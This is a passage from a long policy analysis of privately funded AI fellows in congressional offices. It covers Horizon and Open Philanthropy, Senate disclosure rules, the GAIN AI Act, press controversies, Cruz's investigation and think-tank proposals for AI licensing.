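It isn't clear how this rule applies to Horizon. Open Philanthropy, which got most of its money from one couple, paid for the first group of fellows. If the couple's wish for Congress to take AI risks seriously counts as an "interest", those fellows should have stayed away from AI policy. On that reading, an AAAS fellow sponsored by a nuclear society could not work on nuclear energy, and offices would lose most of the expertise they wanted. If the word covers only financial interests, the rule permits most AI work, though Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic would still have been awkward for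 a fellow drafting rules for AI companies.

Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it has many donors, which could take it outside the single-funder rule. But the Senate committee's guidance also includes a broader version, which bars fellows from working on issues related to the interests of any outside entity that funds their programme. The committee says each case depends on its facts, and I would not expect careful ethics lawyers to agree on how the guidance applies to Horizon.

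### What offices must disclose

Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires supervisors to report the source and amount of pay for anyone who works in the Senate for more than four weeks on outside pay. The supervisor files a report when the fellow starts, at the end of each quarter and when the fellow leaves. Fellows who work full-time for more than 90 days must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

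Well-paid fellows have to disclose their own finances too. In 2025 the requirement covered those who worked more than 60 days and were paid at a rate of at least $150,160 a year. One of Horizon's new senior fellows would have to file, but a fellow on a salary of $130,000 would not.

The House has no comparable system. Stretton, in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, told a House committee that the chamber kept no records of its fellows, which made it impossible to know how many there were. Under the House manual, the sponsoring organisation need only be willing to confirm its role in writing. In POGO's *Congress: Amend House Rules on Congressional Fellows* (2016), six groups, including POGO and the National Taxpayers Union, had asked the House to adopt the Senate's rule.

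Senate offices often failed to follow their own disclosure rule. POGO examined 442 reports on fellows from April 2016 to July 2018 and found that about 14% omitted the source of the money and about 14% omitted the amount. Of the 230 Senate placements in the AAAS directory, only 42% had at least one of the two required forms on file, and 30% had both. For the 2017–18 group, the share with both rose to 50%. These figures are old, and compliance may have improved since.

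A fellow paid by an intermediary has to name only the intermediary, so even a complete form may not identify the original donor. A Horizon fellow's form, for example, should name Horizon but need not mention Good Ventures or Horizon's other funders. When POGO did its study, the forms were not online, and people had to visit a Senate office to read them.

POGO set stricter rules for its own fellows. It published their pay and host offices, had them agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and discussed only employment matters with them during the placement. Stretton said these rules were not an undue burden, but they are easier to follow for an organisation that places a few fellows than for one whose whole purpose is to supply expertise on the subject it cares about.

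### The wrong law for Capitol Hill

Politico gave a different legal basis for these placements, reporting that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits such as Horizon pay fellows in Congress as well as in federal agencies. The Washington Examiner later repeated this. The Act does allow nonprofits to lend staff to federal agencies, but it does not appear to apply to congressional offices.

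The definition of "Federal agency" in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* covers executive agencies, military departments and courts. It also names several bodies that serve Congress, including the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but no member's office or committee. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office is not much like the Library of Congress. House and Senate guidance on fellows relies instead on the exception for educational programmes.

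The Act's other conditions also fit Hill fellowships badly. According to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the lending organisation must have employed the person in a career position for at least 90 days beforehand. The agency and the organisation sign a written agreement and decide how to share the cost. OPM also says agencies should not use the Act to help people change careers, which is much of what Horizon offers.

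The executive branch does use the law in this way. When Jason Matheny worked in the Biden White House, he used the Act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown think tank. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan and the government reimbursed it each month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

Someone on loan to a federal agency comes under federal conflict-of-interest law, including a ban on taking part in matters in which the lending organisation has a financial interest. For a fellow in Congress, the main safeguard against such conflicts is the judgment of the member, who benefits from the fellow's free help.

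### What fellows do all day

According to POGO's *Strengthening Congressional Committee Rules*, fellows' work is often indistinguishable from that of permanent staff and generally includes research and writing legislation. An Open Philanthropy web page from the programme's early days also listed "drafting legislation" and educating members and colleagues about technology among the duties applicants could expect.

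Nine of the 15 TechCongress fellows for 2026 list AI among their subjects, but none works on AI alone. One, in Senator Brian Schatz's office, covers AI governance along with online safety, data privacy and modernising the Senate. Another, with Representative Matt Van Epps, covers science, space, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education. Funding a placement like that would buy a donor very little work on any single issue.

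TechCongress says its fellows' achievements include helping to organise the 2023 Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing at which OpenAI's Sam Altman testified. The hearing helped put AI regulation on the Senate's agenda. Organising a hearing can involve finding witnesses, writing background memos and suggesting questions, but TechCongress doesn't say which of these its fellows did, or whether the hearing would have been different without them.

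It also says that fellows helped draft the House antitrust subcommittee's report on technology monopolies, which came out of the 16-month investigation that Lenhart recalled. The programme credits other fellows with managing an investigation of the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's allegations and "driving enactment" of a law against imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang. The last claim sounds generous, given how many members and aides it takes to pass any law, and the programme will naturally describe its fellows' work in the best light because it has to raise money every year.

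The host offices are more guarded. When Politico asked about Horizon fellows in 2023, Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, was helping with the senator's plan to license AI developers. Rounds's office did not reply. Photographs showed at least two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich, inside a closed Senate forum on AI that September.

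Senators occasionally credit fellows in public. In 2016 Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked Benjamin Reinke, a fellow on her committee, for working "day and night" on a large energy bill. The American Nuclear Society paid Reinke $60,000 that year, and it had lobbied for nuclear provisions that were later added to the bill. Reinke wrote on the society's blog that he had worked on the bill and several amendments. POGO considered this an apparent conflict of interest. The evidence for Reinke's role is unusually good for a fellow, but POGO could not establish which sections of the bill he had worked on.

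### The GAIN AI Act

The same problem affects the best-known bill linked to a Horizon fellow. In September 2025, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Banks's office had hosted a Horizon fellow.

The bill would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced AI chips. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) requires a licence to export such chips to most countries. To sell to a country under a US arms embargo, or to certain countries with close military links to one, the seller would also have to certify that it had given Americans the first chance to buy. This would mean publishing the price and quantity, waiting at least 15 business days for American offers, and giving those offers preference. The seller would also have to certify that it had no backlog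 of American orders, did not expect the sale to create one, and was not giving foreign buyers better terms. The Commerce Department would have to refuse a licence to any seller that did not provide this certification.

The bill defines an advanced chip by its processing performance, performance density and memory bandwidth, and takes some of those terms from existing export rules. For example, it covers any chip with a total processing performance of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6. These details show knowledge of the subject. A specialist fellow could have supplied them, but so could a committee aide, an outside group or someone in Warren's office, which has hosted a TechCongress fellow.

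Little about the fellow's role is on record. The Washington Examiner reported that while the fellow was there, Banks's and Warren's offices drafted joint letters raising concerns about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. The bill came later, and Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. Horizon said that it takes no policy positions and that hosts entirely direct its fellows' work. Any further claim about the fellow's influence is inferred from the timing and from the fact that many effective altruists support export controls.

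I think the fellow quite likely did some work on chips, because an office with a technology specialist would be foolish not to ask for help with a technology bill. It is much less clear that the fellow, or Horizon's donors, caused the bill. Banks had his own reasons. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) quotes him calling it "simply an American first amendment" to the defence bill. Its stated aim was to get chips to American companies, startups and universities. The bill never mentions catastrophic risk, and national security hawks already wanted tighter controls on chips for China.

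Microsoft and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also supported the bill, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). In MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, the group celebrated the Senate's vote. If the bill's wording did come from outside Banks's office, a fellow is only one of several ways it could have got there.

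The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 in a package of supposedly uncontroversial amendments, but the House version of the defence bill did not contain it. Transport Topics reported in *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* that Nvidia and the White House opposed the measure and that lawmakers left it out of the final text. A fellow can help an office write a technically sound bill but cannot match the lobbying of a large company whose sales the bill threatens.

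By July 2026 Banks and Warren were leading a push to add three other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the next defence bill, and the Senate's package of amendments was expected to include all three, according to an article reposted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). Their persistence is a further reason to think the senators' own views mattered more than any one aide.

### Hiring a specialist directly

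An office can avoid the question of who pays by hiring its own specialist. Zwetsloot told Politico he hoped government offices would one day have permanent experts, making programmes like Horizon unnecessary. Stretton wanted Congress to spend more on staff for much the same reason.

Representative Nathaniel Moran took a small step in that direction in October 2026, when he announced a post for an AI fellow. The fellow will work only on AI, alongside the aide who already handles the subject. Irwin reports that Moran wants someone with expertise in AI, policy research or national security. Under the ethics manual, anyone appointed to a job on the House payroll is an ordinary employee, even if their title is "fellow". If an outside organisation sponsored the post, the rules on fellows would apply, and Moran could not raise the money for such a programme himself.

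Like the senators who host outside fellows, Moran was already interested. Besides his incident reporting bill, he co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act in July 2026, which would require leading AI companies to keep the ability to shut down or throttle their models. He told Irwin he was also looking at a proposal from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, that combines parts of both bills. A specialist on staff full time would be able to compare the three texts in detail.

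The new fellow will still lack the access committee staff have. Moran sits on the Ways and Means Committee, which handles tax, the Ethics Committee and the select committee on China. The China committee has technology specialists but cannot mark up bills or send them to the floor. Moran's fellow can help him write a bill and find co-sponsors, but aides on other committees will do most of the detailed work if the bill advances.

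## The 2023–2024 press dispute over funded congressional staff

Horizon's fellowships became a public controversy on 13 October 2023, when Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told him that one donor's fear of future catastrophes was steering Congress, perhaps to the benefit of AI companies with ties to that donor. Over the next year, other outlets repeated the charges and a senator opened an investigation. A conservative newspaper revived the charges in 2025.

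### The two Politico articles

Bordelon named six congressional hosts of Horizon fellows. Three were Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the top three lieutenants on AI legislation to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. The fourth was Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed with Josh Hawley that AI developers should need a licence. The other two were the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Other Horizon fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks that Open Philanthropy also funded.

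Six offices is a small number for a network that "took over Washington", though these six had much more influence over AI bills than most. Bordelon had little evidence of what the fellows did there: a web page that listed drafting legislation among a fellow's likely tasks, photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate forum, and what the offices chose to tell him. According to the offices, the fellows with Young and the Senate Commerce Committee worked mostly on other subjects, so at most four of the six worked mainly on AI policy.

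The accusations grew stronger as the story spread. Four days later, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". She presented this as Silicon Valley trying to sway officials from the inside, and repeated Politico's mistake about the law behind the congressional placements.

*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), published on 3 December, described another group of fellows, funded partly by AI companies. In October the AAAS had placed six AI specialists in the Senate. They worked for Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, as well as Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly and the Banking Committee. Two of the six had worked for big technology companies. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money,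 and foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest. Horizon contributed $150,000 of what its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, called "leftover general funds".

The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and also advised OpenAI. At a dinner in July, he warned the head of the AAAS that its next class of fellows would not start until September 2024, too late for the debate on AI. The AAAS agreed to a special group of fellows. Mundie then wrote to friends, many of whom ran the companies, to ask for money, and added a small amount of his own. The programme went from idea to launch in two months.

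### Hidden funding

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism and AI companies. He compared it to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a supposedly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that lawmakers would take advice without knowing the interests behind it.

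Zwetsloot gave a more mundane explanation in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). When the fellowship began, he had never run a nonprofit and had no charity to receive the money, so Open Philanthropy housed the project for its first round. He said the plan was always to make it independent. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told Politico that his organisation had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows even in that first round.

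The record of the first group mostly supports them. Open Philanthropy published a web page with fellows' names, biographies and hosts. The entry for Heinrich's fellow, who had come from Nvidia, is in the present tense, so it probably went up while he was working in Heinrich's office. An organisation trying to conceal its role would be unlikely to do that. Horizon's website also disclosed that Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

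Skaggs had a better case about the later money. Levine would not disclose Open Philanthropy's later spending on fellows, and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy named two other donors, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, but gave no amounts. Senate disclosure forms don't provide this information, because they have to list only Horizon, not its donors.

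By late 2023, anyone who looked could find out who had started the programme, but not who was paying for most of it. That falls well short of the deliberate disguise Skaggs inferred from the structure. Politico did not report that any host office had been unaware of Open Philanthropy's role.

### Conflicts of interest in drafting bills

Tim Stretton, who ran POGO's work on congressional oversight, described Horizon's programme as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress" because of Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft bills or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain.

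Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He later told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns down donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. Levine called it "misguided" to think that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees were seeking money.

The host offices mostly said that their own members and staff were in charge. Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator "is the decider" on policy. Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions and put consumers ahead of industry. The House Science Committee said its fellow worked under its policy staff to advance the committee's priorities, which included innovation and American competitiveness. In December, a spokesperson for Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Banking Committee, and an aide to Wyden gave Bordelon similar answers about the AAAS fellows.

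These statements are probably true, although an office would be unlikely to tell a reporter if an outsider had written its bill. Supervision is also a limited safeguard, because offices take fellows who know things the permanent staff don't. A senior aide can reject a fellow's recommendation, but will struggle to notice an option that the fellow left out of the memo.

Stretton's wording also blurs the difference between an AI company and a philanthropist who has invested in one. The evidence for a financial motive was weak. Moskovitz had promised to give away any returns from Anthropic, and neither Stretton nor Politico identified a provision written by a fellow that would have made either company money. The policy motive is much harder to dispute, because Open Philanthropy openly wanted the government to act on catastrophic risks from AI and paid for people to work on AI in Congress. By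 Stretton's standard, that is enough to keep those fellows off AI bills, even if nobody stood to profit. The Senate's rules are less clear, and Politico did not report that any office had broken them.

The closest to a concrete example was in Blumenthal's office, which would not say whether its fellow from OpenAI was working on the senator's licensing plan. Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing. Zwetsloot, who had spent a few months at OpenAI as a contractor, pointed out in his Chronicle interview that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of them. That is a fair reason not to guess people's views from their last job, but it doesn't show what this fellow did.

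### Screening for belief in catastrophic risk

Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that its fellows disagreed about those risks. But Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, that described the programme as open to people who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. By October 2023, that wording was no longer on Horizon's fellowship page.

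The rest of the document is less damaging. It welcomes "ideological diversity" and says that applicants need not hold any one worldview. Overall, it looks more like a mild preference than a test. Zwetsloot's denial may also have been accurate when he made it, since Horizon was running the selection itself by then. But the document shows that the programme's description of its ideal applicant in its first year partly reflected the funder's interests. Horizon would have done better to admit that and explain what had changed.

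The fellows' later work gives Horizon some support. Zwetsloot mentioned fellows who worked on auditing AI tools for equity, on technology infrastructure in Africa and on Russian biotechnology, and one who helped run the government's free Covid test programme. The Washington Examiner, which was otherwise hostile, reported that some fellows had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. An unnamed source close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows doubted effective altruism and export controls.

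No one has published evidence that would settle the matter, such as how applications were scored or a survey of accepted and rejected candidates. Even that evidence might miss the main effect, because a new fellowship in AI and biosecurity whose funder is known for worrying about catastrophes will attract many applicants with the same worry. The group could then lean that way even if the fellowship rejected no one.

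### Crowding out present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that AI systems already introduced bias, spread misinformation, and threatened copyright and privacy, and that a fixation on existential danger would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. Venkatasubramanian called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely they were and how anyone knew. He also argued that Congress pays attention to a technology issue only briefly, so advocates may get just "one shot".

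A spokesman for RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. CSET, which Open Philanthropy also funded, said some of its researchers emphasised present harms. Zwetsloot answered that fellows and their hosts set their own agenda.

Whether funded fellows displace work on present harms depends on which resources are scarce. A fellow adds working hours to an office, so permanent staff who were dealing with bias or privacy can carry on. In Hall and Deardorff's model, though, free help on one issue can draw an office's own effort towards it. Fellows also can't add hearing dates, committee votes or a senator's attention, the resources Venkatasubramanian was talking about. The critics were right that displacement could happen, but they did not point to a bill on present harms that stalled because an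 office was working on extinction risk.

The next summer, the Senate Commerce Committee approved bills on both kinds of risk at one meeting, which suggests that the main obstacle was elsewhere. On 31 July 2024 it approved the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, which would have given the government's AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis. The committee's *Executive Session* (2024) record shows that it approved the Take It Down Act, on intimate deepfakes, the same day. Transformer, a news site on AI policy, reported that the committee also approved a bill requiring risk assessments from companies that deploy the most critical AI systems.

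The setback for work on bias that day was an amendment from Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican. The committee adopted it to stop federal agencies from encouraging equitable design or assessments of disparate impact in AI. Cruz also dismissed catastrophic risk, calling the existential dangers "all theoretical" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. The Take It Down Act, which he had introduced with Amy Klobuchar, became law in May 2025, when Congress had still imposed no safety duties on the developers of frontier models.

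Raji's argument about resources was stronger. In September 2023 a group of civil rights and consumer organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen, held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI's present harms, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought this loose alliance could not match Open Philanthropy's network, which she called "so organized" and which had money and a shared ideology.

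### Licensing and the large AI companies

Raji also feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push Congress towards licensing requirements that only a few companies could meet, which would entrench the leaders, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine disagreed, writing that rules aimed at frontier models would impose costs only on companies with vast resources. Start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage, he argued, because their less dangerous systems would be exempt.

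Both can be right about different competitors. Suppose a licence costs $10 million per model and applies only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A start-up that spends $20 million on training pays nothing, as Levine said. The licence adds 5% to the costs of a challenger that spends $200 million, but only 0.5% to those of a leader that spends $2 billion. Such licensing leaves small developers alone but makes it harder for medium-sized ones to catch up, and that is the competition the leaders have most reason to fear. Catching up would be harder still if the agency took a year over each application.

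The two companies disagreed on licensing. Altman supported it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Clark's public opposition weakens the claim that Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic explains the push for licensing.

Some recipients of Open Philanthropy money promoted licensing, and one RAND researcher sent a proposal to about 40 congressional aides. Bordelon reported no case of a Horizon fellow in Congress promoting licensing. Congress never enacted the Blumenthal–Hawley plan, so there is no record of who would have gained from it.

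### Company-funded fellows and ordinary lobbying

Levine and Zwetsloot had defended Horizon by pointing out that the AAAS and TechCongress also paid for technology fellows in Congress. The December article made the AAAS a much more awkward precedent. Stretton's objection applied more strongly to the AAAS's AI group, because Microsoft, Google and the others had a direct commercial stake in the rules. He said most people would be concerned if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee. His position was consistent, and POGO limited what its own fellows could work on.

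The defences were familiar too. The AAAS said no company could influence who became a fellow or where they went, and four of the five companies stressed that they had played no part in those decisions. Microsoft declined to comment. Mundie said he had acted entirely on his own initiative, and OpenAI confirmed that he had not acted on its behalf. But Mundie, who advised two of the donors, had thought up the programme, chosen its subject and raised much of its money. Bordelon's account of Mundie's role is more specific than anything he reported about Open Philanthropy's role in Horizon after the first year.

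The company-funded fellowships were slightly more open about their funding, since the AAAS named the five companies and gave their combined share. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation went further, advertising the posts of its two technology fellows in House offices as "presented by" Google and Facebook. Zach Graves, who ran the right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation, objected to this arrangement even though it was disclosed. "Is it illegal? Probably not," he said, and then called it almost certainly unethical.

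TechCongress had tried to avoid the problem. Its founder, Travis Moore, had worked on a cybersecurity bill as a House aide a decade earlier. He found nobody in Congress who could answer his questions, so he went to a big technology company for help. "That made me deeply uncomfortable," he told Bordelon. TechCongress began with money from the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but by 2023 it refused corporate funding and relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford. It also avoided programmes built around a single technology, and Moore considered it a red flag if an applicant wanted to work only on AI. This policy addresses more of the critics' complaints than anything Horizon or the AAAS offered, but a fellow with a general interest in technology may know less about AI.

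Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, complained that fellows, whatever their programme, usually leave within a year or two and take their knowledge with them. Moore said two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could, partly because offices lacked the money to hire them. Wyden's aide said a larger budget for staff would reduce the need for fellowships.

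Ordinary lobbying is far bigger. Lazzaro reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, about one twenty-sixth as much, and that paid for think tank and agency placements as well as congressional ones. The companies' lobbying also covered many subjects besides AI. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* cites the watchdog OpenSecrets' count of 460 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023, up more than 190% in a year. Industry lobbyists were briefing aides with slides and papers, and both lawmakers and lobbyists credited this campaign with the lack of new AI regulation.

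Spending is a poor way to compare Horizon's influence with the industry's, however. A lobbyist registers, names the client and leaves when the meeting is over. A fellow sits in on internal discussions, sees drafts and speaks to other offices on the member's behalf, so a dollar spent on a fellow probably buys more access than a dollar spent on a lobbyist. But the fellow owes loyalty to the office, and the funder cannot properly give the fellow instructions. Horizon's critics could reasonably hold it to a stricter standard of disclosure than a lobbying firm, but they had less reason to treat its influence as greater than the industry's.

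The industry can also reach aides without employing them. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that the ITI Institute, a technology industry nonprofit, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas. They met executives and lobbyists from companies such as Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung, which wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Some of the aides worked for co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. The objection that fellows shape what lawmakers hear about AI applies to this trip as well.

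### Cruz's investigation and the clause on fellows

In July 2024 Cruz wrote to four federal agencies about AI staff paid by outside organizations. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he wanted to know whether the agencies had used such staff to carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The agencies had finished all the tasks due within 180 days but had hired only 150 people for AI roles, so he suspected that outside-funded fellows had done much of the work. He was guessing, and his letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) lists other possibilities, such as pausing other projects or giving existing employees more duties.

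The letter relies heavily on press reports. Cruz cites Bordelon's October article for the critics' concerns about fellows, and a March 2024 New York Post article for the claim that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. The Post said in its headline that effective altruists were "secretly" placing followers in the White House. Cruz's conclusion that large AI companies were shaping policy from the inside doesn't follow, because Moskovitz was a donor and investor and did not run an AI company. Cruz also names two officials who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but their past jobs had nothing to do with who paid fellows.

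Cruz had a good point about records. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets nonprofits pay for staff in federal agencies, and the government kept poor track of them. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that the Government Accountability Office told Congress in 2022 that the federal personnel office did not know how often agencies used the Act. The National Science Foundation alone had asked for money to help support 1,630 such positions without disclosing which organisations the people came from. In September, Cruz also asked RAND to identify all its employees, fellows and consultants who had worked with or for the federal government, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024).

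The dispute also affected a bill. A draft of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* from before the July committee meeting has no section on fellows in its table of contents. The version the committee sent to the Senate in December, available on the U.S. Congress website, adds one titled "Certifications and audits of temporary fellows". Cruz very likely proposed it, given his letters a few weeks before the meeting and the several amendments he won there.

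Under this section, a fellow and the head of the agency would have to certify that the fellow will not perform "inherently governmental functions", meaning work that only government employees should do. Each year the agency's inspector general would report how many fellows it used, what they did, under what legal authority, and who paid them. The reports would go to congressional committees and the White House budget office, with no requirement to publish them.

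The bill died when that Congress ended, but Young and Maria Cantwell, who had chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, included the clause in a new version they introduced in 2026, according to the committee's text. A section with the same title appears in Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act*, a House discussion draft, and in a Senate draft from Sen. Blackburn.

A clause in Young and Cantwell's bill would require federal agencies to report who pays the fellows who carry out the Act there. The bill has no similar requirement for fellows in Congress, whose placements started the dispute. Young's own office had a Horizon fellow in 2023, and so did Cantwell's committee.

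The publicity does not seem to have deterred congressional offices. Horizon has since placed several more groups of fellows, and Rounds, whose fellows featured in both Politico articles, has a TechCongress fellow in 2026. It is still hard to tell how much Horizon depends on Moskovitz and Tuna.

### The charge returns from the right

In November 2025 Robert Schmad of the Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, took up the subject again, accusing Horizon of deploying a "small army" of fellows who at times worked on policies that effective altruists cared about. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* had used the same phrase for the movement's followers in Washington two years earlier. Schmad focused on limits on advanced chip exports to China, and on Senator Jim Banks, who introduced the GAIN AI Act after his office had hosted a fellow.

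He had evidence of a kind Bordelon had lacked, because Horizon had published profiles of two fellows that mentioned export controls. One had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, at the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, had studied how they might reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to stay in government. The profiles establish that fellows worked on a policy many effective altruists support. But export controls are central to both hosts' work, so any new employee there might have had the same assignment, and the link to Banks's bill still rested on timing.

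The accusation had also changed. In 2023 the critics feared that fellows would help AI companies by writing rules that protected them from competition. Schmad was writing about a bill that Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker and one of the industry's richest companies, fought hard to stop. A conflict of interest was still possible, because American AI developers could gain from being first in line for chips. But Schmad reused Stretton's 2023 remark about the AI industry putting its staff into Congress, which is an awkward fit for a bill that Nvidia opposed. His count of placements also included more Republican offices than Democratic ones, which makes Horizon look less partisan.

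Eight days later the Washington Examiner published another investigation, into technology donors who fund fellowships for journalists. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Trump administration was itself attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Critics of the attacks called them a distraction from growing public concern about AI's risks.

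## Research institutes and model bill text

Many of the ideas fellows work on come from research institutes outside their office. The institutes publish papers, brief aides and testify at hearings. A few organisations also write bills themselves. By 2026 these included the AI company Anthropic, whose confidential draft bill leaked that October and angered many people who wanted a federal safety law.

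### From a finding to a clause

A research finding goes through several versions before it can become law, and each version settles questions the last one left open. One example is the idea that outsiders should check AI companies' safety tests.

A developer testing its own model has reasons to be lenient, and a paper can recommend outside evaluators on that basis without going into further detail. An aide being briefed will want to know who counts as an evaluator, who pays, and what happens if the evaluator finds something alarming. Testimony at a hearing puts the recommendation on the public record and may persuade a legislator, but it rarely includes wording that a drafter could use.

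The next version is a memo or framework that lists provisions, such as the one Anthropic (2026) published in June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Within six months of enactment, these companies would have to start using at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would examine the company's most capable models, read its unredacted risk report and publish a review. Because companies might shop around for the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

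That is detailed for a policy paper but too loose for a statute. A drafter has to decide what "qualified" means, whether evaluators need a licence, which agency would issue it, and whether the agency can tighten the criteria later. A busy aide may not notice these choices. The bill that Anthropic's staff later drafted from this framework let evaluators certify themselves.

### Institutes that take no positions

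Most research institutes stop well short of writing bill text, partly because tax law limits lobbying by charities. They also have reputations to protect, since an institute that campaigns for one party's bill may no longer be welcome with the other party.

For its article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico asked the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), RAND and CSET about their grants from Open Philanthropy. CNAS, a Washington think tank that works mainly on defence, said it "does not take institutional positions on policy issues". RAND said it has strict rules against funders influencing its analysis, and CSET said it has complete discretion over its research and recommendations.

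Staff at research institutes are much freer to take sides than the institutes themselves. Paul Scharre of CNAS has advocated licensing for advanced AI. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, did the same before the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*. An aide who hears a proposal from RAND's chief executive will probably treat it as having some of RAND's authority, even if RAND has never endorsed it. This suits the researcher but makes it harder for the aide to tell who supports the idea.

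### RAND's licensing proposal

Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND who had worked alongside Matheny in the Biden White House, used this freedom in 2023. On 19 April he emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. The plan was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional aides from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet.

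RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email's contents and said Alstott had wanted secrecy because the plan was not final. People often circulate unfinished work to get comments, but circulating this plan privately meant that dozens of aides could read a proposal for regulating a whole industry while most opponents of licensing had no chance to criticise it. The figure of 40 aides is Alstott's own, and some of them may never have opened the file.

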